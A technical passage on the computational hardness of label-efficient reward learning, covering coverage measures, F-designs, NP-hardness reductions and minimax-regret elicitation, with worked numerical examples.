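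A third option is to replace the policy's uncertainty with the average variance factor of the state-action pairs it visits. This average is an upper bound on the true factor, and because it is linear in the visit distribution, an ordinary planner can maximize it. But it doesn't account for independent errors partly canceling. Suppose each of the 80 pairs has its own feature and gets the same number of labels. A deterministic policy that spends equal time in all 20 states then has an average factor of 80 but a true factor of 4, so a developer who relied on the average would collect 20 times as many labels as needed.

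The search inside a general algorithm can be NP-hard even when the best design is obvious. In the left-right task, for example, picking a direction at random in each state makes the design matrix the identity and gives every deterministic policy a variance factor of exactly 20. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, this design is optimal for scores of whole trajectories.

Free text rarely has such symmetry. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ texts of 30 tokens, and their features come from a neural network. The envelope distribution avoids the search because a formula gives the weight of each text, although drawing samples from it can take a lot of computation. Most developers search a small pool of sampled answers. This shows how uncertain the reward is within the pool but does not bound the uncertainty outside it.

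Restricting the policies can make even ordinary planning hard. For example, a developer might allow only blends of a few policies already known to be safe, with the same blending weights in every state. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best blend is NP-hard, and gives an efficient method for cases where the original policies visit largely the same states.

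### Rich reward classes

For linear rewards, the matrix V(ρ) shows how well the labels cover a policy. A general class F of rewards has no such matrix. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, define coverage by looking for two rewards in the class that agree on the labelled answers but disagree about the policy:

coverage(ρ, π) = max over f, f′ in F of (average of f − f′ under π)² / (ε + average of (f − f′)² under ρ)

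Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large value means poor coverage, because f and f′ are hard to distinguish using the labels even though they assign very different values to π. For linear rewards with unrestricted weights and ε = 0, the formula gives φ_πᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ_π, the familiar variance factor. The *nonlinear F-design*, which Alekh Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the ρ that minimizes the largest coverage value. It extends G-optimal design to arbitrary reward classes.

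An F-design can exploit structure that a linear design with one feature per answer would miss. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 answers is good, and that the rewards of ten further answers encode its number in binary. Any two possible reward functions then differ by 1 on at least one of the ten code answers, so dividing the labels evenly among those ten keeps every coverage value at or below 10. Spreading the labels evenly over all 1,034 answers allows values up to about 345. Qin and Zhang use a similar "cheating code" example to show that a worst-case measure much like the eluder dimension can greatly overestimate how hard exploration is.

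Unfortunately, even evaluating coverage is NP-hard. Qin and Zhang prove this with only two answers, Y and Z. They start from a 3-CNF formula, which is a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" on variables that are true or false. Deciding whether any assignment of the variables satisfies every condition is a standard NP-hard problem. The reward class contains a reward that is 0 on both answers, plus one reward for each assignment:

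- on Y, the reward is always 1
- on Z, it is 0 if the assignment satisfies every condition, and 1 otherwise

Suppose every label is on Z. If some assignment satisfies all the conditions, its reward agrees with the zero reward on Z but differs from it by 1 on Y. The coverage value for Y is then 1/ε, which is above 2 because ε < 1/2 in the theorem. If no assignment satisfies all the conditions, every reward that differs from the zero reward on Y also differs from it on Z, and the value is at most 1. Computing coverage to within one half would therefore reveal whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

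The difficulty comes from the number of rewards. With 100 variables, the class contains more than 10³⁰ rewards, although 100 bits specify any one of them. A neural network likewise represents an enormous number of rewards with a short program. But the theorem covers reward classes in general and doesn't prove that coverage is hard to compute for a particular network.

A second theorem covers the reverse case, with only two rewards but a huge number of answers. Each answer is now an assignment. One reward is 0 everywhere, and the other is 1 on assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the rest. The two rewards differ only on satisfying assignments, so any near-optimal F-design must put at least 55% of its labels there. An answer drawn from the design would then satisfy the formula more than half the time. So no fast method can find near-optimal F-designs in general, unless fast randomized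 methods can solve every problem in NP. For text, the analogous task is to find an answer on which two reward models disagree when they agree on nearly all answers.

Qin and Zhang get around both results by replacing coverage with a larger quantity that is easy to compute and optimize. The table gives their choices in this report's notation, where y is a single answer.

| Setting | Upper bound on coverage | Best worst-case value |
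|---|---|---|
| Finite list of answers | 1/ρ(y) | number of answers |
| Reward is an increasing function of a linear score | s² · φᵀV(ρ)⁻¹φ | s²d |
| No policy gives an answer more than 1/h times as often as a base model μ | (1/h) · Σ μ(y)π(y)/ρ(y) | 1/h |

In the second row, s is the ratio of the function's steepest slope to its shallowest. For the logistic function with scores between −5 and 5, s² is about 1,400, so the bound can be far above the true coverage. The first row does not account for anything the rewards have in common. It gives 1,034 in the cheating-code example, whereas labelling the ten code answers achieves 10.

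Qin and Zhang also note that exact coverage is easy to compute when the reward class is given as a table, with one row per reward and one column per answer. An ensemble of 100 reward models scoring a fixed list of answers gives such a table, with only 4,950 pairs of rewards to check. But the result applies only to those 100 models, and the true reward may differ from all of them.

### Worst-case regret over the plausible rewards

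A developer can also reduce regret directly instead of limiting uncertainty. In *minimax-regret elicitation*, the developer keeps the set of all rewards consistent with people's answers so far, finds the policy whose largest regret over this set is smallest, and asks a question chosen to reduce that regret. The process repeats until the policy's largest regret falls below the tolerated level. If the answers are reliable and the true reward is in the set, the policy's true regret is then guaranteed to be below that level too.

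If people answer without noise and the reward is linear, each comparison restricts the weights by one linear inequality, so the plausible rewards form a polytope. Finding the policy with the best worst-case *value* over a polytope is easy, because a linear program can solve it as a two-player game in which one side picks a visit distribution and the other picks a reward. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues is also easy to optimize once the features are fixed, because its lower bound on value is concave in φ_π.

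Worst-case *regret* is harder, because it compares the policy with the best policy for each reward. The left-right task is enough to prove this, now with d states. Let going left in state i earn rᵢ and going right earn −rᵢ, where the rᵢ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. A policy that tosses a coin in every state earns 0 on average, while the best policy earns Σ |rᵢ|. Now suppose it is also known that

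a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_d r_d = 0

for some positive whole numbers aᵢ. The coin-tossing policy can have a regret of d only if every rᵢ is +1 or −1, and then the equation divides the numbers aᵢ into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a division exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. For example, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 allow an equal division, so the largest regret is 3. The numbers 3, 1 and 1 don't, and the largest regret is 2⅔. Even computing the worst-case regret of a single given policy is therefore NP-hard.

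Regret is a convex function of the reward, so its largest value occurs at a corner of the polytope of possible rewards. If there are few corners, one can find the best policy for each and then use a linear program to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. For an ensemble of 100 rewards, this takes 100 planning runs and one linear program, and the resulting regret bound also holds for every weighted average of those rewards. But if each of 60 weights can vary independently within a range, there are about 10¹⁸ corners, too many to plan for individually.

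Uncertainty about where actions lead makes the problem harder still. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) states that minimizing regret relative to an existing policy is NP-hard, but shows that it becomes easy if the existing policy's transitions are known exactly. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the hardness proof applied only to a restricted set of policies, and prove hardness without that restriction.

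Engelen and colleagues also show that checking the corners is no longer enough. In one of their examples, a transition has an unknown probability x, and one policy beats another by

x(1 − x) / (4 − x)

This is 0 at both ends of the range and peaks at x ≈ 0.54. For uncertain transitions in general, checking a policy's worst-case regret is provably as hard as deciding whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real numbers, which is at least NP-hard.

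Even worst-case value can be hard to optimize when transitions are uncertain. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states can deviate from their expected behaviour at once, to avoid planning for everything going wrong together. It proves that finding the best fixed policy in advance is then NP-hard, even if each state's possible behaviours lie on a line between two extremes.

### Working around hardness

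NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs of a general problem, but a developer has to solve only one instance, which may be small or have helpful structure. Pillai and colleagues could check every combination of 12 two-level factors. With 20 factors there were too many combinations to check, so they used integer programming.

Small changes in structure can decide whether a problem is tractable. Maximizing xᵀGx over a ball is a routine eigenvalue calculation, but maximizing it over the corners of a cube is NP-hard because it includes max-cut as a special case. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, find a similar boundary for learners whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, with an adversary free to choose the rest. They give a fast learner for the case where the options and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis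 is a set of linear equations meeting a technical condition. Its total regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard. Their result matters for misspecified rewards because it doesn't require any hypothesis to describe the world completely.

When an exact calculation is infeasible, an approximation may overestimate or underestimate uncertainty or regret. An upper bound is safe but may require far more labels than necessary, as the average variance factor did. A search over sampled rewards or policies gives only a lower bound. It can find a plausible reward under which the policy does badly, but failing to find one doesn't show that the policy is safe.

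Computing both bounds can settle a particular case without solving the partition problem. With the numbers 3, 1 and 1, dropping the equation gives an upper bound of 3 on the coin-tossing policy's regret, and trying r = (⅔, −1, −1) gives a lower bound of 2⅔. A developer who can tolerate a regret of 3 can therefore accept the policy, while one who can tolerate only 2 must collect more labels.
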